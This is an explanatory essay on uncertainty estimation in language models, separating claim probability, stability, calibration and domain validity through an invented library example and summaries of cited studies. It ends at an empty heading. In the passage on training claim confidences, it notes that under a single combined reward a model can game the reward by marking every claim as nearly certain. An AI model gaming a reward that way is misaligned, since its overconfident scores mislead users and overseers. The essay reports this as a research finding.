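# Claim probability, stability, calibration and domain validity in AI uncertainty

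## Four different questions about one uncertain answer

Uncertainty estimation for language models means attaching a number, such as "80% sure", to an AI system's answer and working out how far to trust that number. The number can be good in one respect and bad in another. It may barely change when someone asks again, even though the answer is false. It may match how often answers are correct across thousands of quiz questions but be misleading for questions of a different sort. Researchers measure these properties separately, with different data, and much confusion comes from treating a result about one as a result about another.

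### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Less probable tokens come up more often at higher temperatures, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token.

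One prompt can lead to many answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes an open-source model that was asked for the same date three times and told to answer only if it knew. It answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all wrong.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most but not all of the variation for someone using a model over the internet. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the rest mainly to changes in server load. Computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total, and the order depends on how many requests the server is processing together. That small difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the text can then continue differently.

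A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1, taken from a model or its outputs, that someone offers as the probability that an answer is true. The model may write the number itself, or software may compute it from token probabilities or from how often an answer recurs. None of these methods guarantees that the number can be trusted as a probability.

### The library example

In an invented example, a user wants to know when a small town's public library opened. The user words the question five ways and samples 20 answers to each wording. Of the 100 answers, 80 give 1911 and the rest give other years, so the confidence score for the claim "the library opened in 1911" is 0.80. Someone had earlier run the same procedure on general trivia questions and compared the scores with the known answers.

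Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used a similar procedure in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They put each question to a model 100 times at temperature 1, took the most frequent answer, and compared its frequency with its accuracy. In every model they tried, more frequent answers were more often right, and for OpenAI's o1-preview the frequency roughly equalled the accuracy. These models date from 2024, and the questions were unusual because their writers kept a question only if at least one of four trial answers from OpenAI models was wrong.

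The answer 1911 is either right or wrong, and the town's records would settle which. Until someone checks them, the most anyone can have is a probability, such as 0.80, that the claim is true given some stated body of information.

The total of 80 doesn't show whether the 0.80 holds across wordings. Each of the five wordings might have produced 1911 in 16 of its 20 samples, or four might have produced it every time and the fifth never. In the second case, a user who happened to pick the fifth wording would not have seen 1911 at all. Some variation between wordings is due to chance. If every wording had an underlying rate of 0.80, the share in a batch of 20 would typically differ from that rate by about 0.09, so counts between 14 and 18 are no evidence that the wording matters.

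Calibration concerns whether claims scored 0.80 are true about 80% of the time. The claim about the library cannot show this, however many times the user asks about it, because a single claim is either true or false. Suppose the trivia check contained 500 claims with scores close to 0.80. If about 400 of them were true, the procedure was well calibrated at that level.

The check on trivia may not apply to local history. Popular trivia appears many times in the text that models learn from, while the opening date of a small library may appear on one web page or none. Answers assigned the same 0.80 could be correct 80% of the time on trivia and 50% of the time on local history, and the trivia check would not detect the difference.

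In notation, let y be 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let s be its confidence score.

- Claim probability is P(y = 1 | information). Its unit is one claim. It needs evidence that bears on that claim, and a statement of what the evidence is.
- Stability is a small spread among s₁, s₂, …, sₖ, the scores that one claim receives from different wordings or fresh batches of samples. Its unit is one claim measured repeatedly. It needs repeated outputs and no answer key.
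- Calibration is P(y = 1 | s) = s at every level of s. Its unit is many claims. It needs their scores and an answer key.
- Domain validity is P_A(y = 1 | s) ≈ P_B(y = 1 | s), where A is the population of questions behind the check and B is the population to which the new question belongs. Its unit is a pair of populations. It needs answers for a sample from B or, failing that, good reasons to think A and B alike in whatever affects accuracy.

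The line for calibration is a plain version of the definition in a survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Their definition averages over questions and generated answers together, so it doesn't refer to any individual claim.

Stability is the easiest of the four to measure because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an advantage of its tests of how scores respond to changes in wording, particularly where correct answers are hard to establish or disputed. But stability cannot by itself show that 1911 is the right year, because it is measured without checking the facts.

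### "Confidence", "reliability" and "uncertainty"

The vocabulary makes all this harder than it has to be, because the usual words each do more than one job.

In machine learning, "confidence" nearly always means a probability expressed as a number. In ordinary speech, and in some professional reporting, it describes how much evidence supports a judgement and how good that evidence is. Intelligence agencies and climate assessors put the two on separate scales. A higher probability can rest on weaker evidence. The probability that a fair coin lands heads is only 0.50, but the evidence for that figure is excellent. The library's 0.80 is higher, but it rests on 100 outputs of one model and no documents. Anyone who reports "0.80" as "high confidence" risks switching from the first meaning to the second without noticing.

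"Reliability" is a worse term because it has two technical meanings. In measurement theory it means repeatability, so a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too heavy every morning is reliable. In weather forecast verification it means calibration, so forecasts of a 70% chance of rain are reliable if it rains on about 70% of those days. A chart of stated probabilities against observed frequencies is therefore called a "reliability diagram". *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) uses such diagrams to show overconfidence in models further trained to follow instructions. It also reports that 68.4% of one class of these models' confident errors are rigid, meaning that repeated sampling reproduces the identical false name. Those errors are reliable in the first sense but are failures of reliability in the second. Using "stability" for the first sense and "calibration" for the second avoids the ambiguity.

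The term "stability" has both a narrow and a broad use. Xia and colleagues use it only for a score that stays the same when an answer's form changes but its meaning doesn't, and "robustness" for a score that stays the same when the prompt changes. The broader use covers both rewording and resampling and fits the library user's question better.

"Uncertainty" may describe the spread of possible answers to a question, or doubt about one answer. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) write the first as U(x), which depends only on the question x, and the second as a confidence C(x, s), which also depends on a particular response s. A common measure of U is entropy, the sum of −p log p over the possible answers, where p is each answer's probability. It is zero when all the sampled answers agree and grows as they vary more.

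In the library example, if the 20 samples that don't give 1911 all give 1912, the entropy is about 0.72 bits. If they give 20 different years, the entropy rises to about 1.59 bits, while the score for 1911 stays at 0.80. Liu and colleagues point out that uncertainty about a question can be fairly low even when confidence in a particular answer is also low. This is true of 1912 in the first case, which has a confidence of 0.20 but is an answer a user might well receive. The combination is common in text generation because the software draws the answer at random and does not always pick the most probable one.

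Lin and colleagues found that confidence predicts whether a given response is correct better than uncertainty does, but many papers use the two words as opposites. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) explain the distinction with the capital of France, where uncertainty concerns the distribution over Paris, Toulouse, Lyon and so on, and confidence concerns the probability of Paris. They still treat the terms as antonyms because their method works before the model generates an answer, so it cannot list the alternatives.

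A spread of answers need not come from ignorance, either, because some questions have more than one defensible answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl, as of 2023. Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. Samples would split in the same way over when a library opened if it started in a rented room in 1911 and moved into its own building in 1912. Other questions have no true answer. *Rethinking the Uncertainty* (2024), a review that separates uncertainty, confidence and reliability, warns that models may express high certainty about what would have happened had the United States lost its war of independence.

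### One property without another

A model can keep answering a question wrongly when it is asked again in different ways. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took factual questions that two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had answered wrongly, and asked them again with paraphrases, altered instructions and different sampling settings. For 62% of the questions, at least one variant produced the right answer. For 36%, none did, and no answer expressed doubt. When the researchers added an instruction that invited "I don't know", this group shrank to 4%, and questions that never got a right answer but did get an expression of doubt grew from 2% to 32%. Much of the persistent error without doubt therefore came from prompts that didn't offer that option. A question could also count towards the 36% with a different wrong answer each time, so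 the figure measures persistent error and only loosely measures stable scores.

For scores themselves, Xia and colleagues have a cleaner case. They asked 11 models to state their confidence and varied the instructions while the question stayed fixed. Among wordings that led to equivalent answers, the stated confidence hardly moved: its standard deviation averaged about 0.01 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 0.02 on PopQA, which asks for facts about people, places and works, many of them obscure. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.15 on SciQ and 0.61 on PopQA. The scores were about equally steady on both sets and far worse calibrated on the second, which is the one a small town's library more closely resembles. (The study did not test scores that come from counting repeated answers, so it does not speak directly to the library's 0.80.)

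A small average change in confidence can still matter for individual claims. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) held two models' answers fixed and asked for the confidence again with equivalent prompts. The change of prompt alone moved the scores of between 4.0% and 9.1% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8. A user who acts only on scores above 0.8 would treat those answers differently depending on how the prompt was worded.

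Scores can also be calibrated without carrying any information about which claims are true. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each, about half of the answers correct overall. A predictor that gave every answer 0.5 had a calibration error of zero but ranked true answers above false ones no better than chance. Another predictor used only the question's difficulty. It was almost perfectly calibrated and ranked answers well across questions, but it gave all answers to the same question the same score, so it could not help someone decide between 1911 and 1912.

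*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested models on judgements of cause and effect. It found that prompting a small Gemma model to reason step by step brought its stated confidence closer to its average accuracy on three datasets, but did not consistently improve its ability to separate correct judgements from incorrect ones.

The table puts such splits in terms of the library, with invented figures.

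| Case | What happens | Holds | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable but false | Every wording gives 1911 in 16 of 20 samples; the library opened in 1913 | Stability | Truth of the claim |
| True but unstable | 1911 is right; four wordings always give it and the fifth never does | Truth of the claim | Stability |
| Calibrated overall but unstable on this claim | 80% of trivia claims scored 0.80 are true; the score for 1911 runs from 0 to 1 depending on the wording | Calibration | Stability |
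| Stable but miscalibrated | Every rerun gives about 0.80; only 60% of trivia claims with that score are true | Stability | Calibration |
| Calibrated but uninformative | Every trivia claim scores 0.80, and 80% of them are true | Calibration | Discrimination (ranking true claims above false ones) |
| Calibrated on the wrong questions | Claims scored 0.80 are true 80% of the time in trivia and 50% in local history | Calibration on trivia | Domain validity |

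## What a claim's probability refers to and how it is read from a model

Suppose the user in the library example gets a longer reply: "The library opened in 1911. Andrew Carnegie paid for the building, and the first librarian was Mary Holt." A score of 0.80 attached to this reply could be the probability that the library opened in 1911. It could also be the probability that everything in the reply is true, or that the model would answer correctly if asked again.

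People can easily confuse the model's chance of answering correctly with the chance that a claim is true, because they estimate both by sampling. In the example, 80 of 100 samples gave 1911. If the library opened in 1911, the model's success rate on the question is about 0.80. If it opened in 1913, the success rate is at most about 0.20, and 0.80 is the rate at which the model gives the same wrong answer.

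### Splitting an answer into claims

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to score a long answer. Software splits the answer into sentences or claims, scores each one, and can then combine the scores into a single score for the whole answer.

Simple rules can find sentences, but extracting claims usually takes a second language model. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write each claim in at most 15 words and replace every pronoun with what it referred to. The library reply has two sentences but three claims. With only one score for the second sentence, the user could not tell whether to doubt the claim about Carnegie or the one about Mary Holt. Bouchard and colleagues found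 that scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences.

The probability of the whole answer can be far below the probability of any claim in it. If an answer contains ten claims, each true with probability 0.95 and independent of the others, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The average of the ten scores is still 0.95. That average is the share of claims one should expect to be true, and it is a poor answer to the question of whether the text is free of errors. (Abbasli and colleagues combine claim scores by their mean or their minimum, and neither is the probability that every claim is true.)

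The probability that every claim in an answer is true depends a good deal on whether the errors are independent. With ten claims at 0.95, it can be anything from 0.50, if no two errors ever occur in the same answer, to 0.95, if errors always occur together.

Errors in long outputs tend to occur together. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested more than 50 models on long-output tasks with exactly one correct answer, such as multiplying two matrices or writing the complement of a DNA sequence. A program can check every matrix entry or DNA letter, so the results do not depend on a language model to split up the output and judge the pieces. When 15% of the earlier entries or letters in an output were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time.

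That could just mean that hard problems produce many errors. To check, Amit and colleagues edited the earlier letters in a model's DNA answers and had it generate the next letter again. They chose DNA because a wrong letter doesn't change what the next letter should be. Inserting errors lowered the accuracy of later letters by more than correcting errors raised it. So the probability of a late claim depends partly on what the model has already written, and multiplying separate claim probabilities will often underestimate the probability that the whole answer is correct. The size of the effect in ordinary prose is less clear, since a DNA letter is not much like a fact about a library.

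In the same experiments, models' scores were often a poor guide to which claims in an answer to check. A common measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct item has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Amit and colleagues compared units within a single answer, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7. The scores ranked whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, much better. Models trained to reason at length before answering got more units right than matching models without that training, but their scores were worse at separating right units from wrong ones.

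Training can improve the scores a model gives its claims, though the gains so far are uneven. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a model to list its claims, each with a confidence, before writing the final answer. They trained the confidences and the accuracy of the claims in separate stages. If a single reward covers both, then as the claims become more accurate, the model can earn most of the reward by marking every claim as nearly certain.

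On FactBench, a set of requests for factual answers, AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of claims with similar scores, fell from 0.162 to 0.136. On a set of requests for biographies, the share of true claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189 and AUROC fell slightly.

Abbasli and colleagues adjusted claim scores after generation, without retraining the model, and their results were similarly mixed. With GPT-4o, ECE was 0.006 on trivia questions but 0.412 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. The model repeated the misconceptions fluently, and the scores reflected that fluency. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method's ECE was 0.200 even on trivia, worse than the 0.046 obtained from the plain likelihood of the whole answer. Splitting an answer into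 claims makes it clear what each score refers to, but adds no evidence about whether the claim is true.

### One response or the model's success rate

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish two possible targets for a score given to a question and its answer. In response calibration, the target is C, the correctness of one particular response (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). In capability calibration, it is μ, the share of responses that would be correct if the model were sampled on that question infinitely many times. They estimated μ from 100 samples per question, which gives a standard error of at most 0.05.

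They measure the distance from either target with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between scores and targets. For one question with score s, the two losses are related by

(s − μ)² = E[(s − C)²] − μ(1 − μ).

The capability loss equals the response loss, averaged over the responses the model might give, minus the variance of correctness.

If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and the score is 0.7, the loss is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 for a correct response and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 for a wrong one. The expected response loss is therefore 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.25. Subtracting the variance of correctness, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, leaves a capability loss of 0.01, which is the square of the 0.1 difference between the score and the success rate. The score is fairly accurate, but its expected response loss is no lower than that of always giving a score of 0.5, which is also 0.25.

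The variance term doesn't contain s, so if someone has to fix the score before seeing a response, the best choice under both losses is the success rate μ. The targets differ only when the score can depend on the response. For the answer "1911", the ideal response score is 1 if the library opened that year and 0 if it didn't, however often the model would have given some other year. Users want that score when deciding whether to believe the answer, and μ when deciding whether to pay for more samples.

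Yang and colleagues tested the second use with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For independent samples it equals 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ, where μ is the model's success rate on the question. If μ is 0.1, pass@64 is about 0.999. But someone who estimated μ from a single response would usually see a wrong answer, set μ to 0, and predict failure at any k.

They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to predict μ. They then compared its predictions with predictions based on whether a single response was correct. The table gives the mean squared error of each on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

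| Model | One response's correctness, pass@1 | One response's correctness, pass@64 | Probe, pass@1 | Probe, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.0349 | 0.0804 | 0.0373 | 0.0148 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0542 | 0.1536 | 0.0471 | 0.0134 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0243 | 0.0440 | 0.0216 | 0.0028 |

The comparison favors the single response, because it uses that response's true label rather than an estimate. Even so, the single response's prediction error grows with k, while the probe's shrinks. An imperfect estimate of μ can therefore beat perfect knowledge of one response when predicting many responses. This finding is more useful than the result for the measured success rate itself, whose prediction errors of at most 0.0005 follow almost from the definition.

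### Token probability

There are five common ways to get a score out of a model. Researchers had introduced all of them by 2023, using models much weaker than today's, so the original results are mostly of historical interest. Recent tests still rely heavily on fairly small open models, because several of the methods need access that companies don't give to users of their largest models.

The oldest method uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. If these are p₁, p₂, …, p_T, the score is

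P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T.

A text's score under a model is the probability that sampling at temperature 1 would produce exactly that text after a given prompt. If "1911" takes two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, its score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Longer texts get lower scores because each extra token multiplies the score by another number below 1. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35. Many researchers therefore take the geometric mean, (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T), which is 0.90 for these ten tokens. This removes the penalty for length, but the result is a typical probability per token rather than the probability of any event. Easy words such as "opened in" can raise it without making a date that follows them any more certain.

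Even the full product is only the probability of one wording, and a claim can have many. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a medical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. One prompt might give the phrases probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and an equivalent prompt might give them 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but the total for the shared meaning stays at 0.60. Dixon argues that this total still needs checking against known cases before anyone treats it as the probability of the patient's condition.

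Some conversions to a 0-to-1 scale make a score less like a probability. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) rescaled the logarithm of the product using the extreme values in their test set, so the same answer would have received a different score in a test set with different extremes. The score still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.841 on trivia and 0.838 on school mathematics for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

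Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, often makes token probabilities a worse guide to accuracy. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities that models gave to the letters A to D on multiple-choice questions. Many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on one letter whether or not it was right. Among models trained to reason, gpt-oss and Magistral did the same, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept more of the probability spread across the options. The results varied more by developer than by model size, which suggests that training methods are responsible, but Müller and colleagues had no access to the training details that could confirm it.

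### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model for an answer and the probability that it is correct, then use software to read the number from the reply. It needs no formula and works on any model that produces text. Yang and colleagues credit the method to Lin, Hilton and Evans, who published a paper in 2022 on teaching models to express uncertainty in words.

Stated confidences usually fail by bunching at the top of the scale. Hobelsberger and colleagues found that their Llama model stated an average confidence of 98.8% on school mathematics but got only 65.1% of the answers right. The AUROC was 0.548, so the small differences in stated confidence were almost useless for finding the errors. Müller and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models repeatedly gave a few high values that had no visible relation to accuracy. Reasoning models did slightly better, most noticeably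 the gpt-oss family.

Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that the quality of stated confidence depends heavily on the model. They asked for confidence in each question before any answer existed, so their scores are estimates of μ. Stated confidence from gpt-oss-20b was the best or second-best method on most of seven datasets. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, stated confidence from Qwen3-8B had a capability loss of 0.467, worse than the 0.311 expected from random numbers. After they adjusted the scores using questions with known answers, the loss fell to 0.027. Because the model rarely gets these questions right, an adjustment that lowers every score will remove most of the loss, so the drop does not show that the model's self-knowledge improved.

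### The probability of "True"

A third method, from Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, shows the model a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score comes from the probabilities of the two possible replies:

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False")).

If the model assigns 0.63 to "True", 0.07 to "False" and the rest to other tokens, the score is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.07) = 0.90. Because the reply is a single word, the original answer's length and choice of synonyms no longer directly affect the score.

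However, the method still reads token probabilities, which instruction tuning can push to extremes. The model also evaluates the answer using the same learned information that produced it. If it has learned a wrong opening date for the library, it will probably rate that date as true.

Yang and colleagues tested a version that asks whether the model can answer a question, with "Yes" and "No" in place of "True" and "False". The probability then refers to the model's success on the question rather than the truth of a particular answer. On SimpleQA, this prompt gave a useful measurement for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, with a capability loss of 0.042, but did worse than random numbers for Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, where the loss was about 0.60.

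### Agreement among samples

The library example used a fourth method: sampling several answers and counting how many agree. Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting over sampled reasoning in 2022. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar added grouping by meaning in 2023, so that "1911" and "It opened in 1911" count as one answer. For m sampled answers, the score is the number with the same meaning divided by m.

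For a claim inside a longer answer, software has to decide whether each of the other samples supports it. The usual tool is a natural language inference model, which takes two texts and gives probabilities that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. With samples y₁, …, y_m and a claim c, the score is

s(c) = (1/m) × [η(y₁, c) + … + η(y_m, c)],

where η is a measure of support computed from those probabilities.

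The choice of η can greatly change a claim's score. Suppose none of the other samples mentions a librarian, so each has a probability of 0.05 of implying that Mary Holt was the first librarian, 0.05 of contradicting it, and 0.90 of doing neither. If η is the probability of implication, the claim scores 0.05. If η is 1 minus the probability of contradiction, it scores 0.95. If η is the probability of implication divided by the combined probability of implication and contradiction, it scores 0.50. Bouchard and colleagues list all three as options in current use. A reader who sees only the final score can't tell whether the samples contradicted the claim or didn't mention it.

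One way to avoid this problem is to turn the claim into a question ("Who was the first librarian?") and sample answers to it. This takes more computation because every claim needs its own batch of samples. Bouchard and colleagues found that the simpler test of whether each sample implies the claim worked as well as, or better than, more complicated methods.

Sample agreement estimates how often a model makes a claim. Müller and colleagues tested four methods on long scientific answers and found that only sample agreement was well calibrated. But a model can also make the same false claim across samples, so agreement and truth need to be studied separately.

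### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict correctness from these activations. It is usually linear and computes the score σ(w·h + b), where h is the activations, w and b are weights learned from questions with known answers, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

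Yang and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, and trained the probe to predict μ. Running the trained probe takes less compute than generating a single token. It had the lowest capability loss on all seven datasets for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and on five of seven for Qwen3-8B. For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence was usually better.

A probe requires access to the model's internals, and each probe needs its own training data. It can also learn features of the training questions, such as their topic, instead of correctness, so it is unclear whether it will transfer to a new field. A probe trained to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly cannot compare candidate answers, such as 1911 and 1912, because its input includes neither.

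### The same answer with different text before it

Researchers have often compared token probability with stated confidence, but they disagree about which is better. Tian and colleagues (2023) favoured stated confidence, while Ni and colleagues (2024) favoured token probability for less common questions. Amit and colleagues also found token-based scores better across at least 50 models. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure token probability.

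Kim and Kang used five open instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets, giving 20 settings of 734 to 1,155 questions each. In each setting, they prompted the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They then froze the guess, the stated probability and the label marking the guess as right or wrong.

The study measured the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities in three contexts, changing only the text before the answer. This was possible because a model can assign probabilities to any text, including text it didn't generate in that context. In the bare context, the prompt was the question followed by "Answer:", and the model's reply began directly with the answer. In the second, the prompt was the question alone, and the reply began with "Answer:". In the third, the prompt was the original request for a guess and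 a probability, and the reply began with "Guess:", as it had when the model first produced the answer.

The mean token score rose from 0.149 in the bare context to 0.732 in the original one. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, with an increase in all 20 settings. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the preceding text must have changed how the answers ranked. Stated confidence was held fixed, so its AUROC stayed at 0.702. On average, it ranked answers better than token probability did in the bare context and worse in the original one.

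The token scores were generally too low in the bare context, where their mean was below accuracy in 18 settings, and too high in the original one, where it was above accuracy in all 20. Their average ECE was almost the same in both, at 0.309 in the bare context and 0.308 in the original, because ECE ignores the direction of an error.

The two signals switched rank in calibration in 8 of the 20 individual settings, and the confidence intervals supported the switch in all 8. In settings where a model got fewer than half the questions right, token probability was never better calibrated in the original context than in the bare one.

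The difference came mostly from the wording of the request. Moving "Answer:" from the prompt to the reply barely changed the comparison. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess, with no mention of confidence, was enough to reverse, on average, which signal ranked answers better. This is probably because a model without the instruction is likely to reply in a full sentence, so it gives the bare word "Paris" a low probability as an opening even when its sentence would go on to name Paris. The likelihood of a full-sentence reply may also vary between questions, which would distort the ranking.

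None of the added text contained evidence about the answers. A claim's probability should stay the same when the evidence does, so at most one of 0.149 and 0.732 could have been the correct average probability of truth, and in most settings neither was. Kim and Kang recommend reading the score and setting any threshold after the prompt that the finished system will use. A correction they fitted in one context did not carry over to another.

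They also tested models' stated confidence in answers supplied to them. For trivia questions with several accepted spellings, models stated 0.114 more confidence in the dataset's main form of the answer than in the first alternative form, though both were correct. Models stated only 0.056 more confidence in a correct answer than in a plausible wrong answer taken from another model. On questions that a model had got wrong, it stated about as much confidence in its own wrong answer as in the correct one. Asking for a number therefore doesn't avoid the problem of wording, even when the prompt is held fixed.

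The shift also appeared in four larger models of up to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in models without instruction tuning, and in multiple-choice questions the better-ranking signal never switched. The tests used short English answers graded by automatic matching. They left out closed models and models that reason before answering, so the exact figures may not hold for those models.

### When stated and internal confidence diverge

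If the number a model states reports its internal level of certainty, the two should rise and fall together. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. They gave 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families eight tasks with fixed options, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and two tasks with free answers.

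For the fixed-option tasks, each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The internal measure was the probability of the chosen option, rescaled so that the options' probabilities summed to 1. For free answers, Zhang and colleagues sampled five responses, grouped them by meaning and calculated the entropy across the groups. Neither measure gives a model's true uncertainty, and they treat both only as signals to compare with its stated confidence.

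Across individual questions, the average correlation between stated and internal confidence on the fixed-option tasks was 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. When both scores were first averaged for each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation between the averages was 0.483. Much of that higher correlation came from mixing instruction-tuned models with other models, because instruction-tuned models tend to score higher on both measures. Among instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation between averages was about zero. For a user deciding whether to accept a single answer, the relevant figure is the question-level correlation of 0.135.

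Instruction-tuned models' stated confidence was also worse calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.287 against 0.191 for base models, which have not had instruction tuning. Its question-by-question correlation with internal confidence was slightly higher, at 0.172 against 0.118, although the difference could be chance. So a model's stated confidence can follow its internal confidence a little more closely and still match its accuracy less well.

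Part of the weak correlation comes from scores that hardly vary. If a model gives almost every answer a 9 or 10, its stated confidence can't reflect differences in the internal measure. Zhang and colleagues compare stated confidence to a lossy channel, in which many internal states produce the same number. Scores with more spread correlated better with the internal measure, but their values were also further from it. A wider range of scores is useful for ranking answers but doesn't guarantee that any of the scores is right.

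Prompting did little to strengthen the correlation between the model's stated confidence and the internal measure. Criticism, approval and even irrelevant text before the question raised stated confidence and weakened the correlation. Asking the model to base its stated confidence on its internal probabilities made no significant difference.

Two facts reduce the concern, raised by Kim and Kang's results, that the internal measure in this study may diverge from stated confidence only because it depends on the preceding text. Most of the study's tasks had fixed options, where Kim and Kang saw the comparison change much less, and Zhang and colleagues found that removing the request for a confidence rating had little effect on the internal probabilities. The study can't establish why the two measures diverge, because it compares finished models and doesn't vary their training.

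A model's stated confidence can be useful even if it only weakly signals whether an answer is right. In a small additional test, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano and combined them by voting. A plain majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by its stated confidence from 0 to 10 raised that to 78.3%, and weights from three verbal levels of confidence gave 75.3%. The weights didn't have to be calibrated, only slightly higher on average for right answers.

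## How far the probability moves under rephrasing and resampling

Suppose the five wordings of the library question gave 1911 in 19, 18, 17, 10 and 16 of their 20 samples each. The score is still 80 out of 100, or 0.80, but a user who tried only the fourth wording would have got 0.50. Some of that spread comes from the wording and some from chance in the sampling, and taking more samples reduces only the part due to chance.

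### What should change a score

A confidence score can change for several reasons when someone repeats a question. Sampling again produces a different batch of answers. The user may reword the question or the request for a confidence score, or paste the same documents in a different order. The model may also phrase the same answer differently, as "1911" one time and "It opened in 1911" the next.

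None of these changes adds information about the library, so a claim probability should stay the same through all of them. Real scores can change a lot, however. Kim and Kang found that an answer's token probability jumped when they changed the text before it.

A score should usually change when the meaning changes. If the user adds a newspaper report of a grand opening in 1913, the score for "the library opened in 1911" should fall. Even with no new evidence, different claims usually have different probabilities, and the rules of probability limit what those can be. If "the library opened in 1911" has a probability of 0.80, then "the library did not open in 1911" must have 0.20, and "the library opened in 1912" can have at most 0.20. A score that stayed at 0.80 for all three claims would be stable but useless, because it would break these rules.

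It can be hard to tell whether two wordings mean the same thing. A town might found a library in 1909 and open it in 1911, so "When was the library founded?" and "When did the library open?" can have different answers even though they look like paraphrases. If the fourth wording used "founded", its lower count could be reasonable because the question was different.

### Separating wording from luck

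The five shares are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.50 and 0.80, and their mean is 0.80. Their variance is the sum of the squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the number of wordings:

(0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.30² + 0²) / 4 ≈ 0.031.

Sampling alone would produce some of this variation. If a wording's observed share in a batch of 20 is p, the usual estimate of that share's sampling variance is p(1 − p)/19. Dividing by 19 instead of 20 corrects for using the observed share in place of the unknown true rate. This estimate averages about 0.007 over the five wordings.

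The variance due to wording is 0.031 − 0.007 = 0.024. This gives a standard deviation of about 0.155, compared with about 0.084 due to sampling in a batch of 20.

If all five wordings had a true rate of 0.80, a spread this large would occur about 0.4% of the time, according to a chi-squared test. The wording therefore almost certainly affects the rate, but five wordings are too few to show by how much. Without the fourth wording, the other four vary less than sampling alone would predict, and the estimated variance due to wording falls to zero. Nearly all of the 0.155 comes from the fourth wording, so the user should check whether it changed the question before relying on the figure.

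More samples of a single wording would never have revealed the problem. A hundred samples of the first wording would give about 0.95, with a standard error of 0.02, and a hundred of the fourth would give about 0.50, with a standard error of 0.05. Each is a precise measurement of how often the model answers 1911 to that wording. The standard error reflects only sampling variation within one wording, so a small standard error doesn't rule out a very different result from another.

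### Dividing a fixed number of samples

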